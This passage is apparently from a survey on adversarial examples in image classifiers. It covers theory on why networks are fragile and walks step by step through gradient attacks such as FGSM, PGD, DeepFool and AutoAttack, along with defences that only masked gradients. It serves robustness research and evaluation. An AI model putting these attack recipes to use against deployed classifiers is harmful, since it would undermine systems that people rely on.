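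The argument for the scaled limit is that it keeps the perturbation equally strong relative to the image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that cropping a natural image or changing its resolution leaves its average squared brightness about the same. The image's l2 norm therefore grows like √d, and a perturbation must grow at the same rate to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. *When cheap gradients fail* (2026), a paper on attacks against quantum classifiers, also compares the perturbation with natural noise. If noise changes each input number independently by a typical amount, its l2 length also grows like √d. A perturbation within the scaled limit is then no larger than the noise already in the data, so a detector that measured only length could not pick it out.

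None of this establishes which changes a person would notice. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concede that the eye is more sensitive to some spatial frequencies than to others, and that finding a norm that matches human perception is a separate research project. Tanay and Griffin object that the l-infinity norm assigns the same size to a change in one corner pixel as to the same change in every pixel, although people see these very differently.

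How the l2 limit should scale with the number of inputs d depends on the threat. It should grow like √d for sensor noise, rounding, or an attacker who may alter every pixel slightly, because the tolerance then applies to each number, but not for an attacker who can alter only a fixed number of pixels. An l2 certificate that has to cover a fixed change per number therefore needs a radius that grows like √d. To keep that guarantee as images grow, the network's sensitivity would have to fall or its margins rise.

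### Random networks have wrong labels close by

A large slope matters only if the score is small enough for a short step to reverse its sign. For a random linear function in high dimension, it nearly always is, because the weight vector is almost perpendicular to the image, like the random directions described earlier. The score is therefore only about 1/√d of what it would be if the two vectors were aligned, and a step of length about ‖x‖/√d along the weight vector is enough to cancel it. For an image with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.5, this step has an l2 length of about 0.5 in any dimension.

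Several theorems extend this to neural networks with random weights. Each proof has to show that the network's gradient does not shrink or change direction too much during the step.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ^2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) studies fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. It proves that, for any given non-zero input x and almost all random weights, following the gradient in very small steps reverses the sign of the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension. The result holds for any input distribution, so the weakness comes from the network and exists even where some other classifier would be robust. However, the condition on layer widths is restrictive, since many networks have a first hidden layer at least as wide as the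 input.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) drops that condition for networks with a single hidden layer and shows that one step is enough. For an input of length √d, the output and the l2 norm of its gradient are both of order 1, so the step needs a length of order 1. For smooth units, the gradient changes by only about 1/√d per unit of distance, so it hardly changes over such a step and the network is nearly linear there. The hidden layer can have any width less than exponential in d. With ReLUs, it must also be somewhat wider than the input. In that case, a single direction, computed from the weights alone, works for most inputs.

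Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) studied deeper networks in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. Their result requires a fixed depth and no exponential gap between the widths of the narrowest and widest layers. The distance to an adversarial example is again proportional to ‖x‖/√d, but the constant in their bound grows exponentially with depth. Some limit on depth is unavoidable. They also prove that if depth grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network can compute a nearly constant function. Such a network has no adversarial examples because its output barely changes with the input.

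*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) showed that even extremely wide networks are vulnerable to small changes. Its results put no upper limit on width and cover many kinds of unit besides ReLUs. The proof shows that the network is almost linear along the line that the gradient step follows, rather than throughout a region. In the most general theorem, the step is longer than ‖x‖/√d by a factor that must grow with d but can grow arbitrarily slowly. The theorem assumes Gaussian weights and an input of length about √d. The length matters for units that stay off until their signal exceeds 1, because a very faint image would switch none of them on and a small change to it would have no effect.

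All these results concern fully connected networks, while most image classifiers are convolutional. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) covers two convolutional cases. In the first, negating any unit's input negates its output, as with some S-shaped units. Only the first layer then has to be convolutional and random, and the rest of the network can have any width and depth. The second is a ReLU network of fixed depth with random weights throughout. The proof shows that nearly all rotated versions of the input lie close to one for which the network's output has the opposite sign. It does not give a way to find the adversarial example.

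The convolutional result is also weaker than its fully connected counterparts because the distance in Daniely's theorems shrinks with the number of channels (the number of values at each position), not simply with the total number of inputs. A raw colour picture has three channels, too few for the theorems to be informative. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes that the distance is not optimal and describes ‖x‖/√d, where d is the full input dimension, as essentially the smallest possible.

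### How close can the boundary be?

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) studies random networks, including convolutional and residual ones, in the limit of infinitely wide layers. It proves that, with high probability, the nearest decision boundary is at least about 1/√d of the input's norm away, up to logarithmic factors, in every lp norm. But along any single direction fixed in advance, the input can move a constant fraction of its l2 length without meeting a boundary. This gap of √d between chosen and random directions is the same as for a flat boundary.

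The guarantee from De Palma and colleagues is more useful for describing scaling than for giving a usable number. For a 224-by-224 colour image with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.5, and a network that keeps the full resolution until its last layers, their formula rules out label changes with 95% confidence only for perturbations that total less than about eleven grey levels, summed over all 150,528 input values. They acknowledge that the constants are not sharp. The 95% confidence also refers to the random draw of the weights, so the formula does not certify any particular network.

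Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, estimated the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the output can change per unit of input change anywhere in the input space. Their starting weights are larger than usual, which can be adjusted for by dividing by √d, a conversion given in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023). With this adjustment, a sufficiently wide network with L hidden layers and no constant terms has an l2 Lipschitz constant of about √ln(eL), up to a fixed factor, and an l-infinity constant √d times as large. Even with 100 hidden layers, √ln(eL) is only 2.4.

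The steepest slope anywhere is thus not much greater than the slope at a typical image, and it depends on d in the same way. For these random networks, a single number can bound the sensitivity at every point and in every direction without being far too high. The proof relies on the weights being independent and random, so it does not give such a bound for a trained network.

Training does not necessarily move the decision boundary very far. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with up to eight layers to separate even from odd MNIST digits, with each image rescaled to a length of 28. For most of the 1,000 images they tried, gradient descent found an adversarial example only a few units away. De Palma and colleagues found that the distance to the nearest adversarial example was very similar in random and trained networks on MNIST, but that training reduced it to roughly a third on CIFAR-10.

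## Why does training leave a network sensitive in so many directions?

Random starting weights make a network sensitive before training begins. Training could in principle remove that sensitivity but mostly doesn't, and researchers have proposed two main explanations. The first is that training images vary in far fewer directions than the input space has, so training may never correct the random weights in the unused directions. The second is that faint patterns in images may predict the label, so a network trained for accuracy learns to respond to them. Experiments so far suggest that each explanation accounts for some of the sensitive directions.

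### Training does not reach directions that the data never use

Like a linear classifier, a first-layer neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x. The training loss depends on w only through this sum, so its gradient with respect to w is always some number times x. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds multiples of training images to w, and after any number of steps

w_end = w_start + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ,

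where x₁ to xₙ are the training images and the numbers c₁ to cₙ depend on how training went.

Take a direction v that is perpendicular to every training image. All the products v·xᵢ are zero, so v·w_end = v·w_start. If the images lie in a subspace of dimension k, there are d − k mutually perpendicular directions like v, and the random starting weights survive in all of them. Later layers make no difference, because they affect only the numbers c. (Adam, a popular training method that rescales the step for each weight separately, can break this rule.)

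Some pixels at the edge of MNIST images are black in every training example. The input from such a pixel is always 0, so training never changes its weight. If an attacker brightens the pixel, the neuron responds according to that weight's initial value.

Enlarging images adds many unused directions. For example, copying each pixel of a 28-by-28 digit image into a two-by-two block raises the input dimension from 784 to 3,136, but the images still vary in at most 784 directions. The four copies always have the same brightness, so every training step changes a neuron's four weights for them by the same amount, and the differences between those weights keep their random starting values. An attacker can brighten one copy and darken its neighbour by the same amount, a pattern found in no training image, and the change in the neuron's response depends only on those differences. Each block has three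 such directions, for a total of 2,352, and they contain about three quarters of the squared length of the starting weights. With eight-by-eight blocks, the share is 98%.

The effect requires random starting weights. Tanay and Griffin found that a linear classifier trained on enlarged digits was no more fragile as a result of the enlargement. This fits the requirement, since the trained classifier showed no sign of random weights left over from the start of training.

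The argument is also weaker for convolutional networks. Daniely proved that they too are sensitive before training, but their first-layer neurons take input only from small patches, often 3 x 3 x 3 = 27 numbers. Patches of photographs vary in all 27 directions, so training can change every first-layer weight. Later layers, whose neurons take in more numbers, may still have unused directions.

### How small a perturbation is enough?

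Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the leftover weights can be enough to change labels. They studied a network with two classes and one hidden layer of m ReLUs, in which training adjusts only the hidden layer's weights. The data lie in a k-dimensional subspace. If an input from that subspace activates a of the m neurons, the part of its gradient in the unused directions almost certainly has an l2 norm of at least

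√( (a/m) · (d − k)/(2d) )

when d − k is large. With half the neurons active and nearly all directions unused, that is about 0.5, however long training lasts.

Melamed and colleagues also bounded the distance to a wrong label. For an input with score f(x), some perturbation in the unused directions changes the label and has an l2 size of at most

8√2 · |f(x)| · (m/b) · √(d/(d − k)),

where b is the number of active neurons that push the score towards the other class. Apart from its sign and length, the perturbation is the same for every input in the subspace.

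The number of unused directions affects the perturbation's length only through the last factor. This factor is 10 when 1% of the directions are unused, 1.4 when half are, and close to 1 when nearly all are. Once half the directions are unused, adding more hardly shortens the perturbation. But the l2 length of an image grows like √d, while the smallest score on a training image grows no faster than about (log d)², because training practically stops once the scores are that large. The perturbation therefore shrinks relative to the image as d grows, for the images with the smallest scores.

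The theorem requires at least 32(m − 1)·ln(m²d) unused directions, which allows at most eight hidden neurons at CIFAR-10's dimension and about 200 for a 224-by-224 colour image. Melamed and colleagues attribute this restriction to their method of proof. The constant in the distance bound is also large. If a quarter of the neurons count towards b, the guaranteed distance is 45 times the score.

If leftover starting weights cause the problem, smaller starting weights should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues proved that the gradient in the unused directions is proportional to the typical size of the starting weights. Reducing that size from 1/√d to about 0.7/d lowers the gradient norm to at most 1/√d. By this first-order estimate, an attacker would then need a perturbation with about the same norm as the image.

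A penalty on squared weights has the same effect gradually. Each training step multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. At CIFAR-10's dimension, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it takes about 87,000 steps to shrink them as much, or about 220 passes through the training set in batches of 128.

Melamed and colleagues trained a three-layer network from smaller starting weights on MNIST digits reduced to their 32 main directions of variation. With the smaller weights, attacks needed larger perturbations, whether they were unrestricted or confined to the unused directions. Attacks confined to the 32 used directions needed perturbations of almost the same size as before. So weights left over from initialization were one source of this network's sensitivity, but not the only one.

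### Real images leave few directions completely unused

Photographs do not lie exactly in a small subspace. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10 images, and 153 directions for 95% of the variance of MNIST. The other 2,856 directions of CIFAR-10 share the remaining 5%, so training does change the weights in those directions, but slowly. In a linear model with squared error, each step of gradient descent closes a fraction ηs² of the gap between a weight and the value it is converging to, where η is the learning rate and s² is the variance of the data in that direction. If s² is tiny, most of the starting weight remains when training ends.

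Images may lie near a curved surface (a manifold) instead of a flat subspace, a case that Melamed and colleagues leave open. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports experiments in which the decision boundary stays very close to the surface the data lie on, so a short step off the surface crosses the boundary.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, gave a geometric reason for expecting trouble when the codimension, d − k, is large. A robust classifier has to be right throughout a tube around the data surface, and this tube has d dimensions even if the surface has only two. Adversarial training covers balls around the training points instead. For a flat two-dimensional sheet with a grid of training points just dense enough for the balls to cover the sheet, their formula implies that the balls fill at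 most π/d of the tube's volume, or about 0.6% at d = 500. (Most of that volume lies near the tube's outer surface, where the perturbations are largest.)

They also trained networks to separate two concentric circles, with radii of 1 and 3, and added input dimensions in which every training point was zero. The networks became steadily less robust as more dimensions were added. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training point, correctly classified nearly all of the same adversarial examples. Moving an input along an added dimension increases its squared distance to every training point by the same amount, so the closest point stays the closest and the label does not change.

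Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also found that most adversarial perturbations were almost perpendicular to the circles, but this is weak evidence. At codimension 500, 93% were within 10 degrees of perpendicular, whereas more than 99.9% of random directions would be. The perpendicular directions also include the one straight towards the other circle, which is not an unused direction.

### Training can favour fragile networks even in directions the data use

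Many networks can fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends to settle on particular ones, a tendency called implicit bias. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that this bias can lead to a fragile network even when a robust one exists.

They considered n training examples of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another, with labels y of +1 or −1. A two-layer ReLU network with a separate neuron for each example is robust, since changing its answer on any example takes a perturbation of length proportional to √d. Gradient descent with very small steps does not find this network. If it fits the data, it approaches a solution of a different problem: keep the weights as small as possible while giving every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. (Strictly, it approaches a point that meets the first-order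 conditions for this problem.) Vardi and colleagues proved that, in every such network, adding or subtracting one and the same vector,

z = η · (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ),

changes the label of every training example. If both classes are well represented, the length of z is at most about √(d/n), up to a constant.

Networks with small weights share neurons among many training examples. If a perturbation moves an input the same small distance along each of n perpendicular examples, its total length grows like √n, but its effect on a neuron those examples share grows like n. Tiny changes to many pixels add up in the same way.

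The vector z is a combination of training examples, so it has no component in the unused directions. Smaller starting weights would not help, because the theorem holds for any starting weights. However, the theorem requires a small training set. Even with exactly perpendicular examples, the limit is about d/3 examples, or 1,024 at CIFAR-10's dimension, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images that are far from perpendicular. In experiments by Vardi and colleagues, the same vector still changed almost all labels when the number of training examples was much larger than d.

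### Many sensitive directions carry information about the label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that networks are sensitive because sensitivity makes them more accurate. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation.

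Low-variance directions can contain features that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Suppose that images of two classes differ along one direction, where their values are normally distributed around +0.01 and −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.005. This direction alone identifies the class 97.7% of the time, yet an l2 perturbation of 0.02 along it moves a typical image of one class to the other class's average.

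To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels looked wrong to people. They chose a target class for each training image and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabeled the image as the target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on unmodified images with correct labels.

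They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that maps each class to one other class. With random targets, the visible content of an image is almost unrelated to its new label. With fixed targets, a network that relies on visible content will consistently give wrong answers on the test set. The table gives accuracy on unmodified test images. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes.

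| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. A follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that, with random targets, a small part of the accuracy may come from traces of visible features in the perturbations. With fixed targets, visible features can only lower the score, so the 43.7% accuracy is harder to attribute to them.

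Perturbations that lie entirely in unused directions cannot produce these results, because real images have no component in those directions. A new network could learn to link such perturbations to the new labels, but the unmodified test images would contain none of them. Its accuracy on those images would be near chance with random targets and probably below chance with fixed ones. At least part of each perturbation must therefore resemble patterns that distinguish the classes in real images.

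Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on these new images produced a fairly robust network. Leftover starting weights cannot easily explain this result either, because ordinary training should leave them in place on the new images as it does on the old ones, unless the new images vary in more directions.

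### Features that share directions inside the network

One possible cause, explored in recent work, is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a hidden layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Ordinary images usually activate only a few features at once, so the overlaps do little harm. But an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features so that their side effects on one target add up.

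Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced both. They could not directly change superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier, to see whether robustness changed, so they tested only whether robustness affects superposition. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as a few active features. These reconstructed the activity of more robust versions of ResNet18 more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

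In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built an artificial task in which they could compute the true class after any perturbation. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, but attacks succeeded when it had fewer. With uncorrelated training inputs, networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks on one network also fooled another. Strong correlations forced nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

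Their evidence from image classifiers is weaker. They measured how well the overlaps between classes in the final layer predicted which other classes' scores an attack would disturb. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when they forced the ten classes through two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. The first correlation is high partly because there are few ways to move in two dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also describes the evidence from deep networks as more indirect than that from toy models.

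Weight penalties may have opposite effects under the two mechanisms. Stevinson and colleagues found that a stronger penalty compressed the final representation from 29 effective dimensions to 6 and raised the correlation they measured from 0.14 to 0.79. Melamed and colleagues proved that a penalty reduces sensitivity in unused directions. These findings are compatible because the correlation describes which scores an attack disturbs, not how small the perturbation can be.

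Superposition can be reconciled with the account of Ilyas and colleagues more easily than leftover weights can. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because adversarial perturbations activate overlapping combinations of useful features. In their account, vulnerability depends on how crowded the hidden layers are, and adding input dimensions matters only if it makes those layers more crowded.

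### Which observations would separate the explanations?

Both explanations can hold for the same network. Its gradient at an image has one part along the directions that the data use and another perpendicular to them, and either can be large. Ilyas and colleagues say that their findings do not rule out other causes. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights.

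Testing whether perturbations transfer between networks can help distinguish sensitivity caused by leftover weights from sensitivity caused by predictive features. Leftover weights are random, so a perturbation that exploits them in one network should rarely fool another with different starting weights, while a perturbation that exploits a predictive feature often should. Ilyas and colleagues found that the designs that learned best from the relabelled images were also most easily fooled by attacks made for the original network, as expected if those attacks exploit predictive features. The MNIST counts by Tramèr and colleagues suggest a mixture of the two causes, since more than half of the damaging directions transferred between fully connected networks but few did between convolutional ones. However, failure to transfer does not prove that leftover weights are responsible, because differently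 arranged features can also prevent transfer.

A more direct test would split each perturbation into the part within the main directions of variation and the part outside them, then repeat the relabelling experiment with each part. If the outside part still fooled the original network, but a new network trained with it learned nothing useful for classifying unmodified images, leftover weights would be the likely cause. If the new network did learn something useful, those directions would contain predictive features despite their low variance. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) still lists the geometry of high-dimensional space, the structure of real data and the properties of neural networks as possible causes of the vulnerability.

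The explanations also differ on whether making a network robust should reduce its accuracy. Removing its response to unused directions should not, because genuine images have no component in those directions, but removing its response to predictive features should. Paiton and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was more than four percentage points less accurate on unperturbed images than a normally trained one. Ilyas and colleagues would expect such a loss, but adversarial training may also lower accuracy for other reasons, such as the network being too small to fit the harder task.

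## How is the most damaging direction found?

An attacker who has a network's weights can look for its sensitive directions by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and following it. The method is the same whether those directions come from leftover starting weights or from predictive patterns. Computing the gradient takes little more work than running the network, however many numbers the image contains. The search usually succeeds, but it can also stall for reasons unrelated to robustness, and for several years researchers repeatedly made the mistake of treating a stalled search as evidence that a network was robust.

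### One backward pass gives all d slopes

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the weight gradients in training, can also measure how the loss changes with each input number, using one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Getting the same information by changing the input numbers one at a time would take 150,528 runs for a 224-by-224 colour image, plus one for the original image.

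In the forward pass, a layer with k inputs and m outputs multiplies its input by an m × k table of weights, and its ReLUs then set negative results to zero. The backward pass starts at the loss and works towards the image. At each layer, it has m rates, each giving the change in the loss per unit change in one of the layer's outputs. It sets the rates of the inactive ReLUs to zero and multiplies the rest by the same table, read by columns instead of rows, to get the k rates for the layer's inputs. This requires another m × k multiplications, so the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass. At the first layer, the k rates are the d entries of the input gradient.

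The saving depends on the loss being a single number. Separate gradients for each of 1,000 class scores would take 1,000 backward passes.

### The best single step

For a small perturbation δ, the loss behaves like the score of a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient g, so the most damaging steps are the ones already given for that case. Under an l-infinity limit of ε, the most damaging step is δ = ε · sign(g), which changes every input by the full ε. Under an l2 limit of ε, it is δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, which points along the gradient. The rise in the loss is the length of δ times the length of g times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when the two point the same way.

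With gradient g = (3, −4, 0) and ε = 1, the l-infinity step is (1, −1, 0) and raises the loss by 7, while the l2 step is (0.6, −0.8, 0) and raises it by 5. These gains are the gradient's dual norms.

The l-infinity step is the fast gradient sign method. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a step of 0.007, less than two grey levels, changed an ImageNet classifier's label for a picture of a panda. A linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of the digits wrong after a step of 0.25. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls the l2 version "Fast Gradient L2".

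On deep networks, a longer step does not always cause more errors. The same survey reports that the sign method gave an ImageNet network an error rate of about 63% to 69% for all step sizes from 2 to 32 grey levels. If the network had been linear over that range, a step sixteen times as long would have moved the scores sixteen times as far. The gradient at the original image evidently does not predict well how the scores change far from that image.

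### Many small steps

The usual remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this procedure, projected gradient descent or PGD, the standard attack:

1. Start at a random point within the allowed distance of the image.
2. Compute the gradient there and take a step of size α: add α · sign(g) for an l-infinity limit, or α · g/‖g‖₂ for an l2 limit.
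3. If the new point is outside the allowed region, move it to the nearest point inside (the projection). For an l-infinity limit, this means cutting each change back to at most ε. For an l2 limit, it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

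A network with two inputs is enough to show the advantage. Let a and b be the changes to the inputs in grey levels, each limited to between −4 and 4, and suppose the margin is

25 − a + b − 2 · max(0, 3a + b − 1),

where the last term comes from a single ReLU. At the original image the ReLU is off, so the margin falls when a rises or b falls. The fast gradient sign method therefore jumps to a = 4, b = −4. The margin there is 25 − 4 − 4 − 14 = 3, and the label survives.

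Steps of one grey level, starting from the original image for simplicity, take a different route.

| Step | a | b | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 21 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | −3 |

The first step switches the ReLU on. From then on, raising b lowers the margin, so the search switches from lowering b to raising it. The fourth step changes the label. A fifth step would take a to 5, and the projection would bring it back to 4.

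Mądry and colleagues found the same pattern in a CIFAR-10 network that they trained adversarially with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly, 56.1% after a single attack step, 50.0% after seven smaller steps and 45.8% after twenty. Restarts also strengthened the attack. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 89.3% after twenty runs of 100 steps.

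They also ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The runs ended at points that were far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, but had very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find points with a much higher loss than PGD does. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist, and random starting points can miss these just as random tests do.

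### Searching for the smallest change

PGD fixes the size of the perturbation and maximises the loss. Other attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The simplest of these runs PGD repeatedly, halving the interval of possible sizes each time.

DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, is more direct. For a linear classifier with two classes, the shortest l2 route to the boundary is exactly

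δ = −f(x) · w/‖w‖₂².

DeepFool approximates the network as linear around the current point, with the gradient in place of w, and takes this step. It then recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the boundary for each rival class and steps toward the nearest one.

The result may be far from the true minimum. In the two-input example, with no limit on a and b, DeepFool's first step goes to a = 12.5, b = −12.5. This changes the label, so the search ends with a perturbation of length 17.7. The nearest point with a different label is only 3.8 away, but DeepFool can't detect it from the slope at the original image because the ReLU is off there.

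Another approach minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's squared length and a term that is lower when the network gives a wrong label. It adjusts the weighting to make the perturbation as short as possible while still causing the wrong label. The l2 attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner works this way. It often needs hundreds or thousands of gradient steps, which is still little computation for one image.

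### Why a search can fail on a fragile network

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to the choice of step size and loss function.

A search with a fixed step size may jump back and forth over the best points if the steps are too large, or run out of steps before reaching them if they are too small. In the Auto-PGD paper's tests, the loss levelled off after a few steps unless the steps were extremely small, and small steps did not give better final results. Auto-PGD instead begins with steps of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point so far.

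Most attacks maximise cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Its gradient is a sum over the classes. The correct class's term is multiplied by one minus its predicted probability, and every other class's term by that class's own probability. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, all these factors are close to zero, and the computer may round them to exactly zero, leaving the attack no gradient to follow. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens once the correct class's score leads all the others by more than about 104.

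A network can reach such scores without being robust. Multiplying all the scores by 11 changes no labels, but it would raise the margin of the ResNet-56 image described earlier from 10.2 to 112. An attack on the cross-entropy would then have no gradient to follow at that image, even though the wrong label is as close as before. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network in which nearly all the gradient entries were zero for this reason. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD effective again.

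Their alternative loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect on it. Across 43 networks, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the new loss. Auto-PGD with the new loss lowered the average to 48.53%. On average, the choice of loss mattered more than the rule for step sizes.

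### Defences that only broke the search

Some defences made the gradient useless by design. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine supposedly withstood attackers with full knowledge of the network, though none came with a proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, which take three forms.

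A defence shatters the gradient if it includes an operation with no useful slope. Rounding every brightness value to one of a few levels is a simple example, because a tiny change usually has no effect and occasionally causes a jump. Athalye and colleagues kept such operations in the forward pass but replaced them with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If an operation's output is close to its input, as it is with rounding, the attacker can skip the operation in the backward pass.

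Other defences transform the image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws. A third group of defences runs the image through a long chain of repeated computations, in which the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows extremely large. Athalye and colleagues attacked these by rewriting the problem in terms of a different variable, so they no longer had to differentiate through the chain.

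Accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences, and to 55% for the seventh. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept an accuracy of 47%.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs of a broken gradient search, such as a single step doing better than many, attacks that never use the gradient doing better than those that do, or random sampling finding adversarial examples that the search missed. The attack's success rate should also rise with the permitted size of the perturbation and reach 100% when there is no limit, because an attacker who can change everything can replace the image with one of another class. An attack that passes these checks may still miss the most damaging direction.

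Obfuscation can also arise by accident. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes networks that were trained on fast-gradient-sign images and resisted attacks computed from their own gradients better than attacks transferred from other networks. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean and perturbed images, can also mask gradients under some settings.

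### A standard suite of attacks

Researchers first responded with advice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a widely used 2019 checklist: design attacks for the particular defence, use several different kinds, and verify that each has run long enough to converge. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow such guidelines could get the evaluation wrong, so they built a fixed suite that needs no tuning. This is AutoAttack, and it has four parts:

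- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD on the new loss, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, a search for the smallest successful perturbation, also aimed at nine classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches and keeps the ones that help, for up to 5,000 tries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks in the suite fail. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 networks.

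The difference between attacks is smaller for networks that are robust for sound reasons, but it does not vanish. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of adversarially trained ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 images at an l-infinity limit of 4/255. A ResNet-101 scored 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack. Swin-L, a larger and more robust design, scored 63.9% and 62.3%.

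A fixed suite of attacks can also overestimate a network's robustness. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, so it also accepts results from attacks designed for one defence and records the lowest accuracy as the "best known". One entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to an already robust CIFAR-10 network that flattens small variations in its internal signals. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, which would be the highest on the list. RobustBench ranks it second because an attack that replaces the flattening operation in the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues did with similar operations, lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, a version of the test with a hundred classes, MeanSparse's accuracy falls similarly, from 44.78% to 42.25%.

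### Training against the search

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues instead look for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

minimise over weights: average over images of [ maximum over allowed δ of loss(x + δ) ].

Each round of training takes a batch of images, runs PGD on them against the current network, and updates the weights as if the perturbed images were training images with the original labels. Danskin's theorem justifies this update for smooth functions, because it shows that the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights is the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbation. ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, but the loss on perturbed images fell steadily in experiments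 by Mądry and colleagues.

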